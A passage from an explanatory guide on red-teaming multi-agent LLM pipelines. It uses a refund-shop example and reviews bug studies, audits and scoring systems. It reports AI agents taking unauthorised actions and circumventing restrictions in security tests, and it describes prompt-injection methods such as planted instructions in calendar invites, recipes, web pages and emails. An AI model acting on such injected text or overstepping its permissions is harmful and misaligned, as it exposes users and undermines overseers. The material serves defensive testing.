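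Bug trackers are closer to real use. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 popular projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent problems, and a researcher reviewed these and kept 944. The researcher then categorized each report by its main problem, and colleagues reviewed the results.

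Problems with orchestration and execution made up 22.0% of the 944 reports, and problems with memory and state made up 14.7%. Another 13.2% were requests for new features, which aren't failures. The most common orchestration problem was poor coordination or handoff between agents, with 62 reports, followed by steps that ran in the wrong order, with 40.

Some of the reports describe flaws that a teardown looks for. One PraisonAI user had tasks that looped and never finished. In Google's agent development kit, updates from agents running in parallel disappeared from the final session state, which looks like a lost update. Both failures happened without anyone attacking the system or forcing an unlucky order of events.

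The percentages are less reliable than the examples. In a trial on 500 random reports, human readers judged 102 relevant and the model selected 110. The two disagreed on 48, so the model found 82 of the 102 relevant reports and missed 20. The overall agreement rate was still 90% because most reports were irrelevant and easy to reject.

The final selection was also much stricter than the trial. It kept 4% of all the reports, whereas readers in the trial judged 20% relevant. At the trial's rate, it would have kept about 4,700 reports instead of 944. Rehman and colleagues refined the model's instructions as they went, which may explain part of the gap. Still, if some kinds of problem were easier to recognise than others, the reported share of each kind could be quite far off.

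Security problems made up 0.3% of the 944 reports, or about three. This share is weak evidence of how secure the projects are, because many projects ask people to report vulnerabilities privately, and a user whose agent obeys a hidden instruction may never notice. AgentFuzz, the testing tool described under code analysis, found 34 exploitable flaws in only 20 open-source agents.

Li, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents*, studied agents that work with images, screens or sound as well as text. They identified 158 bugs specific to such agents from 1,268 reports and code changes in 34 projects. Two researchers first labelled the same small sample, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.42). After they resolved their disagreements, kappa on the remaining reports rose to 0.84. The first score suggests that the categories weren't obvious,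 and another team might have sorted the bugs differently.

Race conditions were one of the root causes. In some cases, the screen changed after the agent had captured it, so the agent acted on something that was no longer there. In others, the agent captured the screen before the result of its own action had settled. These cases involved single agents, but a worker in the refund shop has the same problem when an order changes before the model returns a decision.

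The researchers also built a bug detector and ran it on 12 other agents. It found 61.4% of the known open problems and 31 unreported bugs. So even public projects with active users have a fair number of bugs missing from their trackers.

### What surveys can add

A survey can reach companies that would never publish an incident. The security company SailPoint commissioned a survey of technology professionals and executives for *AI agents: The new attack surface* (2025). The survey found that 80% of companies had seen their agents take unintended actions, and 39% had seen agents access systems without authorisation.

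Those figures are evidence that such trouble extends beyond a few famous cases. But they count companies, so a company whose agents take one odd action in a million jobs counts the same as one with serious failures every day. "Unintended" could also cover anything from a clumsy search to a deleted database. SailPoint has an interest in a high number because it sells software that controls access to company systems. The refund shop can't use the survey to work out how often its own agents will fail.

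### Where the field and the laboratory agree

Three of the four main incidents above had no attacker, but that proportion means little because the cases are a selection of well-documented ones. Mandiant's cases probably overrepresent attacks, since companies usually hire incident responders after a break-in. Still, the accounting agent alone shows that a review limited to attacks can miss very expensive flaws.

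| Flaw | Evidence from real use | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop without an attacker | The accounting agent, and users' reports of tasks that never finish | Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 such flaws by reading code |
| Deliberately inflated bill | Criminals run models with stolen credentials | Malicious tools make an agent do needless work |
| Prompt injection | A criminal group manipulated coding assistants and security scanners | Success rates range from 0% to about 80%, depending on the setting |
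| State race | Bug reports of lost updates and outdated screens | Forced timing produces unsafe writes every time |
| Working around a safeguard | Claude's detours around website restrictions | Agents drop safeguards after a tool fails |
| Forged approval between agents, or misplaced trust in an agent's name | None of the cases above | Both have led to unsafe actions |

Mandiant calls the criminal group in the third row UNC6780. The group used prompt injection during a series of attacks on software suppliers in 2026. Mandiant's account establishes that attackers use the method outside laboratory tests, but it doesn't give a success rate that a team could compare with its own trials.

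Research and actual attacks differ more on inflated bills. Researchers have focused mostly on tools that trick an agent into long, wasteful jobs, while the criminals in Google's report simply stole a key. Thieves can use or sell the stolen computing power, whereas making the shop's agent loop only costs the shop money. A competitor or vandal might still want to do that, so the shop should test for both, but protecting the key seems more urgent.

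Forged approvals and misleading agent names may be missing from the field column because few companies yet run pipelines that rely on approvals and agent names. Attackers may also have easier options. Or these failures may already be happening without anyone recognising them, since a forged approval would look like a valid one from a trusted agent in the records.

### The missing denominator

Public records almost never include the number of pipelines that ran without trouble, so researchers can rarely use them to calculate how often pipelines fail. Anthropic's investigations are an exception, and they show how much the failure rate depends on the choice of denominator.

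Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately enabled internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

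| What the investigators counted | Total | Cases found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's runs with Claude Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first scan of security tests with possible internet access | 141,000 transcripts | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider scan, including many other kinds of work | 481 million transcripts | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. The institute's model had a hacking task, a live connection and no cyber safeguards, so it had an opportunity to go too far in nearly every run. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had little or no such opportunity. The models and the threshold for counting a case also differed. To estimate its own risk, a team should count only the jobs in which the failure was possible.

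The number of cases is uncertain. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only after assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then ran a wider scan for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

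Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample for testing a scan. A scan that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also already knew about these four when it designed the scan.

Ordinary monitoring gives much lower rates than stress tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports destructive action rates of 18 to 25% in coding tests where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of individual responses. The two figures concern different behaviours, so their ratio doesn't show how much stress tests exaggerate the risk. The rate per job would also be higher than the rate per response when a job involves many responses. At exactly 0.01%, a job with 20 independent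 responses would have about a 0.2% chance of at least one circumvention.

Reporting bias distorts comparisons between kinds of flaw too. The number of published cases to expect is roughly

N × p × d × r

where N is the number of jobs, p is the chance that a job fails in a particular way, d is the chance that somebody notices, and r is the chance that the operator publishes it.

Suppose a million refund jobs include 10 runaway loops and 1,000 double refunds. Staff notice every loop from the bill but only 1% of the double refunds, and shops publish a tenth of the failures they notice. The public record would then contain one loop and one double refund, although double refunds were 100 times as common. This may partly explain why bug trackers contain race conditions while the well-known incidents involve huge bills and deleted databases.

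The refund shop can avoid much of this bias in its own records. It knows how many jobs it runs and can pick 300 closed refunds at random, then check each one against the original email, the order database and the payment log. If all 300 are correct, the rule of three puts the rate of wrong refunds below about 1%. If some are wrong, the shop has found failures that no customer had reason to report.

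## How a teardown is organised

A small team can run a teardown in about a week if it agrees on the rules first. Suppose the refund shop assigns five people to the teardown for five working days before it launches a new version of its pipeline.

### Outcomes, permission and stop conditions

The team starts with a written list of outcomes that the shop can't accept:

- The pipeline pays a refund that the shop doesn't owe, or pays one twice.
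- A payment differs from what staff approved.
- One customer's details reach another person.
- One sender's emails delay everyone else's refunds by more than an hour.
- A single job spends more than $5 on model calls.

The team can check each of these in a log or a database, which avoids arguments later about whether an attack worked.

Published reviews have started from narrower aims. In Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, the payments company asked how attackers could use goose, its open-source agent, to compromise its own employees. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned from the security firm before launching Comet, its web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Every attack aimed to make the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker when the user asked for a summary of a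 web page. A single aim lets testers explore one kind of attack in depth, but testers looking for ways to steal email are unlikely to find a loop that uses up the budget.

Next, the team writes down the scope. For the shop, this includes the agents, the orchestrator, the queue, the task records, the payment tool and the approval screen, but not real customers or the payment company's own systems. The pipeline's owner signs this page, with names and dates, and someone checks that the model provider and the hosting company permit such tests.

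The team also agrees when to stop. It halts if real customer data turns up in the test copy, if anything contacts an address outside the permitted list, if spending reaches its cap or if logging fails. It also pauses if it finds a flaw that someone could exploit in the live shop that day, so the shop can disable the affected feature.

Stop conditions work only if somebody is watching for them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The out-of-scope actions took place between July 25 and July 28, 2026. The institute noticed them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data, and staff then ended every run within an hour. The institute had no monitoring specific to the test and is now building it.

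AISI names two other causes that a team can fix by rewriting the agent's instructions. The instructions didn't forbid using the internet to deceive people, and in some runs a mistake in the task description led the agent to infer that no permitted solution existed. But clear instructions aren't enough, and AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on the model's compliance.

### A copy that can't do real harm

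The shop therefore builds a separate copy of the pipeline. The payment service runs in test mode, the email tool saves replies to a folder instead of sending them, and the order database contains invented customers. The copy has its own model key with a hard spending limit, and its network settings allow connections only to the model provider and the payment company's test service.

The agents in AISI's test had open internet access so that they could download tools. The shop can avoid this by installing everything beforehand.

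The prompts, model version, permissions and limits in the copy should match the live ones, and the recorder lists any differences, because even small ones can affect the results. Block's testers planned to hide instructions in calendar invitations. Their early tests went smoothly because they sent the invitations within one organisation, where Google doesn't limit them. When they sent invitations from outside the organisation, they hit a limit of about 50 a day. The payment company's test service may answer faster than the real one, which would make races rarer in the copy than in the live shop.

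### Who does what

One person explains the pipeline, two attack it, one keeps the record and one decides how serious each finding is. The person explaining should have the code open, because people tend to describe what they meant to build rather than what they built. The record keeper notes the time, versions, input and result of every test, and can stop the work without asking anyone.

The person who decides how severe a flaw is needs the authority to delay the launch or fund a repair. Otherwise, the team may launch with a flaw it has agreed is critical.

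OWASP's guidance lists seven roles, from developers to the chief security officer, as well as a governance board and a risk committee. The refund shop can't staff all that, but it can use the list's distinction between the assessor, who keeps the scoring consistent, and the business owner, who decides how much risk is acceptable.

A larger company can test its defenders at the same time. Block's attackers modelled their harmful program on recent real malware, and its detection team spotted the attack, isolated the affected machine and traced what the agent had done. The shop could do something similar by not telling the person who reads the spending alerts when the load test will start.

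### Starting with the cheap methods

The order of work matters because the methods differ so much in cost. The shop's week might look like this:

| When | Work | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Explain the pipeline and list its trust boundaries | Which code to read first |
| Tuesday | Read the code for loops, data paths and missing checks | Which limits and races to test |
| Wednesday | Run loop, race and crash tests with a script in place of the model | Which failures need no further proof |
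| Thursday | Run attack trials with the real model | Which paths need more runs or new wordings |
| Friday | Run load tests at volume, then settle severity and owners | What the shop must fix before launch |

By reading the code for an hour, a team can find that the turn limit resets each time the loop repeats. A load test might reveal the same fault, but it would cost more and wouldn't identify the line to change. If the team reads the payment tool's code and finds that a check is missing, it doesn't need hundreds of paid runs to prove it. A short trial can confirm that the attack works, and the team can use the remaining runs to test boundaries where the model's behaviour determines whether they hold.

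Early results can also be misleading. Block's calendar attack looked promising in testing, but about five days of real invitations produced nothing. The team should keep part of Thursday for paths that looked safe on Monday, because an error in the diagram would otherwise affect the whole week's work.

### The twelve categories in the Cloud Security Alliance guide

The Cloud Security Alliance released its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in May 2025. The guide covers testing, and the separate MAESTRO framework covers threat modelling, so the shop would use the guide after Monday's work. An online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists the guide's twelve categories. The right-hand column applies each one to the refund shop.

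| Category | A test for the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Authorization and control hijacking | Send the refund agent a command from an account that has no right to give one |
| Checker out of the loop | Take the approval screen offline during a $140 refund |
| Critical system interaction | Ask the payment tool for an impossible amount or recipient |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Put a false staff note in a customer's email |
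| Hallucination exploitation | Invent an order number in one agent's output and see who corrects it |
| Impact chain and blast radius | Use the lookup agent's password to try to edit orders |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Change the refund policy that the agents consult |
| Memory and context manipulation | Plant a claim in one job and look for it in the next |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Forge a message from the reader agent |
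| Resource and service exhaustion | Send emails that cause repeated lookups |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Replace a tool's description with a misleading one |
| Untraceability | Try to work out from the logs alone why a refund went out |

None of the table's twelve rows is specifically about races between concurrent jobs, so a team that worked through them all could still miss the $1,400 refund. The shop should add its state tests as a thirteenth row.

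The guide divides the work into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. Snyk's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes these phases in more detail. During preparation, the team maps each agent's expected permissions, chooses targets and sets up logging. During execution, it sends the attack inputs and records every response as it happens. During analysis, it matches the attackers' actions to the agents' logs to find the root cause. It then reports the attack path, the evidence and a fix.

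The guide also suggests measuring the share of attacks that succeed, the time to detect and block an attack, the time to contain it, and the number of harmful actions that nobody noticed. Unnoticed actions are hard to count in a live system but easy to count in a teardown, because the recorder has a list of everything the attackers did.

Trail of Bits began its audit of Comet with a threat model that divided the system into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The auditors then looked at how the assistant's tools, such as those for fetching pages and searching the browsing history, carried data between the zones. This suggested where an attacker's text could enter and where private data could leave. The auditors developed four prompt injection techniques and combined them into several working attacks.

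In the guide's terms, most of this belongs under goal and instruction manipulation. The published account doesn't cover exhausted budgets or missing logs, and it gives no success rates. But the auditors explored their one area in more depth than a team could if it gave each category half a day. In one attack, the first web page contained a fake user message granting permission to share private data, and a second page then used that permission. A team that tested each page separately might not have found either very alarming.

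Block's review relied even less on a list. After the calendar invitations failed, the attackers hid instructions in a "recipe", a reusable workflow that goose users can share, and persuaded colleagues to run it during a fake training session. A typo in the hidden instructions stopped that attack. The attackers then sent goose's developers a convincing bug report, and an employee ran the poisoned recipe while investigating it. The successful attack depended on a helpful person as much as on the agent. This gives the shop a reason to test the approval screen too, by checking whether staff can tell a customer's claim from a fact in the order database.

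### A complete finding record

A finding should contain enough detail for someone who missed the teardown to repeat the test. Here is the shop's record for the false staff note, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A false staff note in an email triggers a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded in full |
| Preconditions | The attacker has an email address and one past order, with no access to the shop's systems |
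| Versions | The exact model, prompts, tools and code in the test copy |
| Path | Email → reader agent → task record → refund agent → payment tool |
| Evidence | In 100 runs, the note reached the record 90 times and caused 20 payments. In 100 runs with honest emails, 97 customers got the right result |
| Observed state | The refundable balance was $0, but the payment log contained a new $7.31 payment. The record named the reader agent as the source of the claim, and no staff approval existed |
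| Effect | Anyone with a past order can take up to $100 per email without a member of staff seeing it |
| Missing control | The payment tool doesn't check the refundable balance |
| Fix | One database operation reserves the amount if the balance covers it. Otherwise, the tool refuses to pay |
| Severity | Fix before launch |
| Owner | The developer responsible for the payment tool |
| Retest | The tool refuses a direct request for $7.31 on this order. The same 100 emails and 50 new wordings cause no payments, and honest customers do as well as before |
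| Remaining risk | A customer can still lie about damage to an order with money left to refund. The business owner accepts this up to $100 |

Teams can easily leave out the observed state. "The agent obeyed the note" could describe anything from a strange sentence in a log to lost money, while a payment against a zero balance is hard to dispute. Listing the missing control on a separate line also keeps the team from recording "the model was fooled" as the cause and rewriting the prompt as the fix.

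*Anatomy of a report*, from the professional auditor Trail of Bits, puts the number of person-weeks on the cover, because a clean result after two days means less than one after two months. Each finding in the firm's reports includes an attack scenario and short- and long-term recommendations. An appendix records whether the client fixed each flaw, and in which version, or accepted the risk and left it open. The shop's report should also list what the team had no time to test.

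### Scoring the finding

In CVSS 4.0, the industry's standard severity scale, an assessor chooses from fixed descriptions of how an attack works and what it harms, and a calculator turns those choices into a score from 0 to 10. The attack with the false note scores 5.3, or Medium, because it works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs only a customer's privileges and does limited damage to the integrity of the shop's data and payments.

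OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and adds points for the agent's capabilities. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the latest version in March. The assessor gives each of ten factors a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. For the refund agent, a reasonable set would be:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
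| Autonomy | 1 | It pays up to $100 without a person |
| Tools | 0.5 | It has few tools, but one moves money |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in the record determines what it does |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses information about one order |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its decisions vary, but within the $100 limit |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The log omits whose claim led to the payment |
| Persistence | 1 | It keeps notes between jobs |
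| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Multiple agents | 0.5 | It relies on two known agents |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its tools, code or instructions |

The total is 5.5. The formula adds that share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, then adjusts for the maturity of the attack and the strength of existing protections:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

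AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.97 when a working demonstration exists, as it does here. The mitigation factor is 1 if protections are weak or absent. So the uplift is 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 2.51, and the AIVSS score is 7.8, which is rated High.

The ten factors measure how much an agent could do with a flaw, and for how long, before a person noticed. This matters because the same injected note would be harmless in an agent that could only draft replies. But all ten factors are weighted equally, so a long memory counts as much as the ability to make payments without approval, even though the false note doesn't use the memory.

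Two careful reviewers could easily choose different factor scores. OWASP's own examples don't always apply the scale in the same way. In a deepfake example, persistence scores 0 because the attack needs no memory, which suggests that reviewers should score the attack and not the agent. The refund agent's persistence would then also be 0. In another example, a poisoned knowledge base gets the full point for self-modification, but the scoring guide reserves that score for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code.

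Such disagreements have little effect on this finding's score. Moving one factor by half a point changes the final score by only 0.23, and removing the point for persistence would still leave it at 7.4. The mitigation factor matters much more. If a reviewer counts the $100 limit as partial protection, the factor falls to 0.83 and the score to 6.5, which is Medium. Another reviewer could keep the factor at 1, because OWASP assumes weak protection unless the assessor can demonstrate otherwise. Reviewers could also dispute the CVSS part. If having a past order doesn't count as a privilege, CVSS rises to 6.9 and AIVSS to 8.6.

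AIVSS also does little to help the shop rank its own findings. Findings about the same agent will often have the same factor total. If their threat and mitigation values match too, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS, apart from ties due to rounding. With a factor total of 5.5, any flaw with a CVSS score of at least 3.5 becomes High. All ten of OWASP's examples are rated High or Critical, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. The system should be more useful to a company comparing similar flaws in several agents with very different powers.

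OWASP warns against averaging scores or reading much into decimals, and it describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as provisional. Because the factor can't go any lower, the score would still be 5.2 if the shop fixed the flaw completely and changed only that factor. The retest is a better guide than the score to whether the shop can close the finding.

The shop has more direct evidence for Friday's decision. The attack produced an outcome the shop had listed as unacceptable, and at 20 payments per 100 emails, a thousand emails could cost it up to $20,000. Scoring severity and difficulty separately, as Trail of Bits does, would also help, because a moderate loss that anyone can cause with an email deserves attention before a larger one that requires a stolen password.

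### From a fix to a permanent test

The shop should keep both parts of the retest for the false note. One part, the direct request to the payment tool, needs no model, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. It can run whenever a developer changes the code, and a failure should block the release.

The results of the email tests are less stable, because an attack can fail when its wording or the model changes. One of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Block also found that an attack tuned for one model might fail on another, even one from the same company. The shop should therefore save each successful email exactly as the attackers wrote it, mistakes included, along with several variations. If an old email stops working after a model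 update, that is only weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

Some changes call for more than these saved tests:

| Change | What to review again |
|---|---|
| New tool | The trust boundaries, every path to the tool, and attacks along those paths |
| New model | Attack trials, results for honest customers, and the cost and length of typical jobs |
| Wider permission | Every action that the agent can now take without approval, and every risk that the owner has accepted |
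| New prompt | Attack trials, results for honest customers and any safeguard that the old wording described |
| New or longer memory | Planted claims, privacy between customers, and rollback |

Accepted risks are easy to forget. If the shop raises its approval threshold from $100 to $500, the loss the owner accepted for each false damage claim becomes five times as large, even though nobody has changed the code that handles such claims.

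OWASP recommends another assessment after changes like these, when new kinds of attack appear, and on a regular schedule. It also advises looking at how changes combine. A new tool that reads delivery companies' messages and a longer memory may each be safe alone, but together they could let a stranger's message influence refunds for months. Changes can also come from outside the company. During Block's campaign, an update to the calendar tool made it miss many of the planted invitations. Another update could make a previously blocked attack possible, so the shop should keep its tools at fixed versions and review each upgrade.

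### Checklists, open attack and continuous tests

A checklist makes a team look at dull subjects. Few attackers would choose to examine log quality or full disks, and neither the Comet audit nor Block's review reports testing whether the agent could exhaust a budget. Checklists also make two reviews comparable. But attackers don't have to stay within a checklist's categories, and Block's attack succeeded only after the team changed its plan twice. The shop should probably use the checklist for most of the week and give its attackers at least half a day guided only by the outcomes it considers unacceptable. It should then add any new attack that works to the checklist.

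Continuous testing has a similar limit, because automated tests mostly repeat attacks somebody already thought of. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines a free Microsoft tool that can hold long adversarial conversations with a model, score the replies and run again after every update. PyRIT doesn't model an agent's state, permissions or tool calls. If the shop used only PyRIT, it could learn that the refund agent had agreed to a false claim, but it would have to connect the results to its payment log to learn whether any money had moved.

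Snyk, which sells a testing tool, suggests collecting prompts from live use for these repeated tests. Real emails would be more varied than invented ones, but the shop would first have to remove customers' names, addresses and order details.

Frequent small tests do have a statistical advantage. An attack that works 3% of the time will escape a 20-run nightly test on more than half of nights. But a month of nightly tests on an unchanged pipeline gives 600 runs, which would almost certainly catch it. The team has to look at the combined results, because a single payment in one night's log is easy to dismiss as a glitch.

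An intensive week is still the better way to find a path missing from the team's diagrams. For a pipeline that moves money, it makes sense to hold one before launch and after any major change, and to run the saved tests in between. A pipeline that only drafts text for a person to check may need little more than the boundary list, the loop tests and a spending cap.

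## Who should review: builders, outsiders and AI models

The developers who built the pipeline, people who have never seen it and AI models can all review its security. They tend to miss different flaws, so the choice of reviewers matters as well as the choice of tests.

### What builders know and what they assume

Builders know about parts of the pipeline that aren't in any diagram. Suppose one of the refund shop's developers wrote a script that puts stuck jobs back on the queue every night. The script runs on a separate server and isn't part of the code under review. If someone stops a looping job in the afternoon, the script restarts it at midnight with its turn count reset. The developer could mention this in the first ten minutes of a review, but an outsider might never find it.

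But the same developer also decided that the refund agent could trust the task record, because only the shop's own software writes to it. The developer has to question that decision, which once seemed too obvious to write down, before listing the record as a trust boundary. Colleagues may not help much, since they probably learned how the pipeline works from the same person.

An outsider can ask why the refund agent relies on the record at all. But someone new may spend two days of a five-day review learning what the builders already know, and may report a check as missing when it exists in the payment company's service.

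### An outside test of a travel agent

*Securing AI agents* (2026), by the consulting firm Milliman, describes a test that shows what outsiders can and can't see. Milliman built a demonstration agent for booking holidays in Cornwall. A supervisor splits each request into tasks and passes them to tools for things like weather and hotels. Milliman then had the security company DeepKeep attack the agent, using automated attacks at scale and researchers who handled the trickier conversations by hand. DeepKeep worked only through the agent's public endpoint, where customers' messages arrive, and never saw the code.

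DeepKeep reported nine findings. A request for everything about every hotel in Cornwall triggered so many tool calls that an outside service reached its rate limit. The testers also persuaded the agent to insert fake records, and they got it to confirm a free night by combining a fake system instruction with a story of hardship.

Perhaps the most worrying attack in the paper came from Milliman's own testing and isn't among the nine. The owner of a cheap hotel adds an official-looking notice to the hotel's database entry, saying that rival hotels have lost their licences. When a customer asks for a room in Newquay, the agent replies that only this hotel is available. Someone who knows that owners can edit their entries will think of this attack much sooner than someone typing into the customer's chat window.

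Testing from outside also makes results harder to interpret. In one finding, the agent disclosed the booking details of a "supposed third party". The details looked private, but only someone with access to the database could check whether that customer existed. Similarly, if an outside tester got the refund shop's agent to announce a refund, the tester couldn't check the shop's payment log to see whether it had been paid.

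DeepKeep also sells a firewall for AI agents, which Milliman later tested. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. But it checked only the user's messages, so it would have missed the false notice in the hotel database. A firm that sells a security product has a reason to focus on the flaws that product fixes, so a team may want to pay the firm to find flaws but choose the fixes itself.

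### What another reviewer adds

The benefit of an extra reviewer depends on how independent that person is. If each reviewer has probability r of finding any given flaw, and their misses are independent, k reviewers together find this share of the flaws:

1 − (1 − r)^k

In Scandariato and colleagues' study of STRIDE, student teams found about 36% of the threats on average. At that rate, two independent teams would together find about 59%, and three would find about 74%.

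If all the teams share an assumption that hides half the threats, and each team independently finds 72% of the rest, then each finds 36% of all threats. Two teams together find only 46%, and no number of teams can find more than half. A weaker reviewer who doesn't share the assumption could therefore add more than another strong reviewer who does.

Experiments on software inspection, in which people read documents or code to find defects, had mixed results on whether adding reviewers helps. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), nine teams separately inspected a document with planted faults, and together they found many more than a typical team did alone. In *An experiment to assess the cost-benefits of code inspections in large scale software development* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues used one, two or four reviewers on a commercial project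 and sometimes added a second team, but neither change significantly affected how well the inspections detected defects. All the reviewers came from one pool of 11 developers, so shared assumptions might explain the result, though the experiment didn't test for that.

Two separate lists also give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose the builders find 12 flaws, the outsiders find 8, and 4 are on both lists. The outsiders found a third of the builders' flaws. If they also found a third of all the flaws, the total is 24:

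total ≈ 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24

The lists contain 16 different flaws, so about 8 remain to be found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same flaws, and it is very uncertain with numbers this small. Even so, it is a reason for the shop to keep the lists separate until both are finished.

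### Imagining that the pipeline has already failed

A premortem takes little effort and helps builders question their own design. Before the launch, the team imagines that the pipeline has failed badly, and each person writes down why. At the refund shop, the person running the session might announce that the pipeline paid out $50,000 in wrong refunds last night. The developers then have to explain how it happened, which makes it harder to argue that it couldn't.

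Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) tested the idea behind the premortem in *Back to the future* and found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. Placing the event in the past instead of the future made little difference by itself. The person running the premortem should therefore state the failure as a fact instead of asking what might go wrong. The experiments didn't test whether the reasons people gave predicted real failures, so they are evidence that a premortem produces a longer list but not that the list is more accurate.

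A premortem can draw only on what its participants know. If only developers attend, they may all blame the model. An employee who used to handle refunds by hand knows how customers exaggerate damage and which orders cause confusion, even if they have never read the code.

### How many known flaws AI reviewers find

AI models can read far more code than a person can in a week. Some of the best evidence on what they notice comes from *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), which tested three models on real vulnerabilities that Airbnb had already fixed. Outside researchers paid through a bug bounty programme, hired penetration testers and Airbnb's own engineers had found these flaws.

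Each model ran as an agent that could read files, list folders and search for file names. It wasn't told what the flaw was, or whether there was one. In the first task, it reviewed the code change that had introduced the flaw. In the second, it searched the code as it stood just before the fix. Another model then judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially fixed the known flaw.

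| Model | Flaws found when reviewing the change | Flaws found when searching the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 18 of 49 (37%) |

The samples are small, and each figure comes from a single run. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on the first task was statistically significant. All three models now have successors, so current rates may well be higher.

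The agents' logs are more useful than the ranking. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing. Most of these changes were small, such as a one-line parameter or a new setting. Raising the refund shop's approval threshold from $100 to $500 would also be a one-line change.

In another case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the same code, which let callers bypass an authorisation check. Sonnet described it as unconventional coding, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation without logging in. But three times, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known dangerous function and reported nothing, though Sonnet reliably spotted that function.

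The instructions seem to matter a good deal. Those for code changes favoured missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm. Those for the second task required the models to map the entry points, trace data and check authorisation, and every model explored about twice as much. The models also started the second task with a list of modified files, so its higher rates don't show that a model would find the same flaws in a large codebase without one.

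All three models consistently missed flaws that matter in a teardown, namely business-logic bugs, resource-exhaustion bugs and long paths that carry a user's input through several services. The shop's missing check on the refundable balance is a business-logic flaw, its endless lookup exhausts resources, and the fake staff note follows a long path. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest that the models and the instructions were both geared towards authorisation flaws. A team could therefore ask the models to search separately for unbounded loops, races and paths to the payment tool, although the study didn't test whether this helps.

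### False alarms

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured only how many known flaws the models found. They didn't count false alarms, because a finding that matched no known flaw might still be real. In one search, Sonnet missed the known flaw but reported eight others in related parts of the same service, all of which could have been real.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examines false alarms from AI-based and traditional detectors run on real software projects. The researchers had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, label 6,442 of the detectors' reports as right or wrong, and they checked a sample of the labels. A large share of the AI-based detectors' reports were wrong. Traditional tools often produced many more warnings, and most of those were false too.

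A model that filters out false alarms can also discard real flaws, as happened with the static analyser IAL-Scan. The shop can use a model to sort findings by urgency, but a person should check any finding the model marks as a false alarm.

### AI reviewers and design

Studies of AI threat modelling seem to contradict each other. Adamov and colleagues compared Microsoft's tool with their own AI-based tool, ThreMoLIA. Microsoft's tool covered 39 of 70 known flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65, including all ten in the AI customer-support feature of a banking application. With only a diagram of that application, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of its 63 flaws, and adding project documents raised this to between 52 and 54.

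*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts on two biometric login systems. The tools did poorly overall and were particularly weak at finding the threats that experts had identified. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models quickly found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

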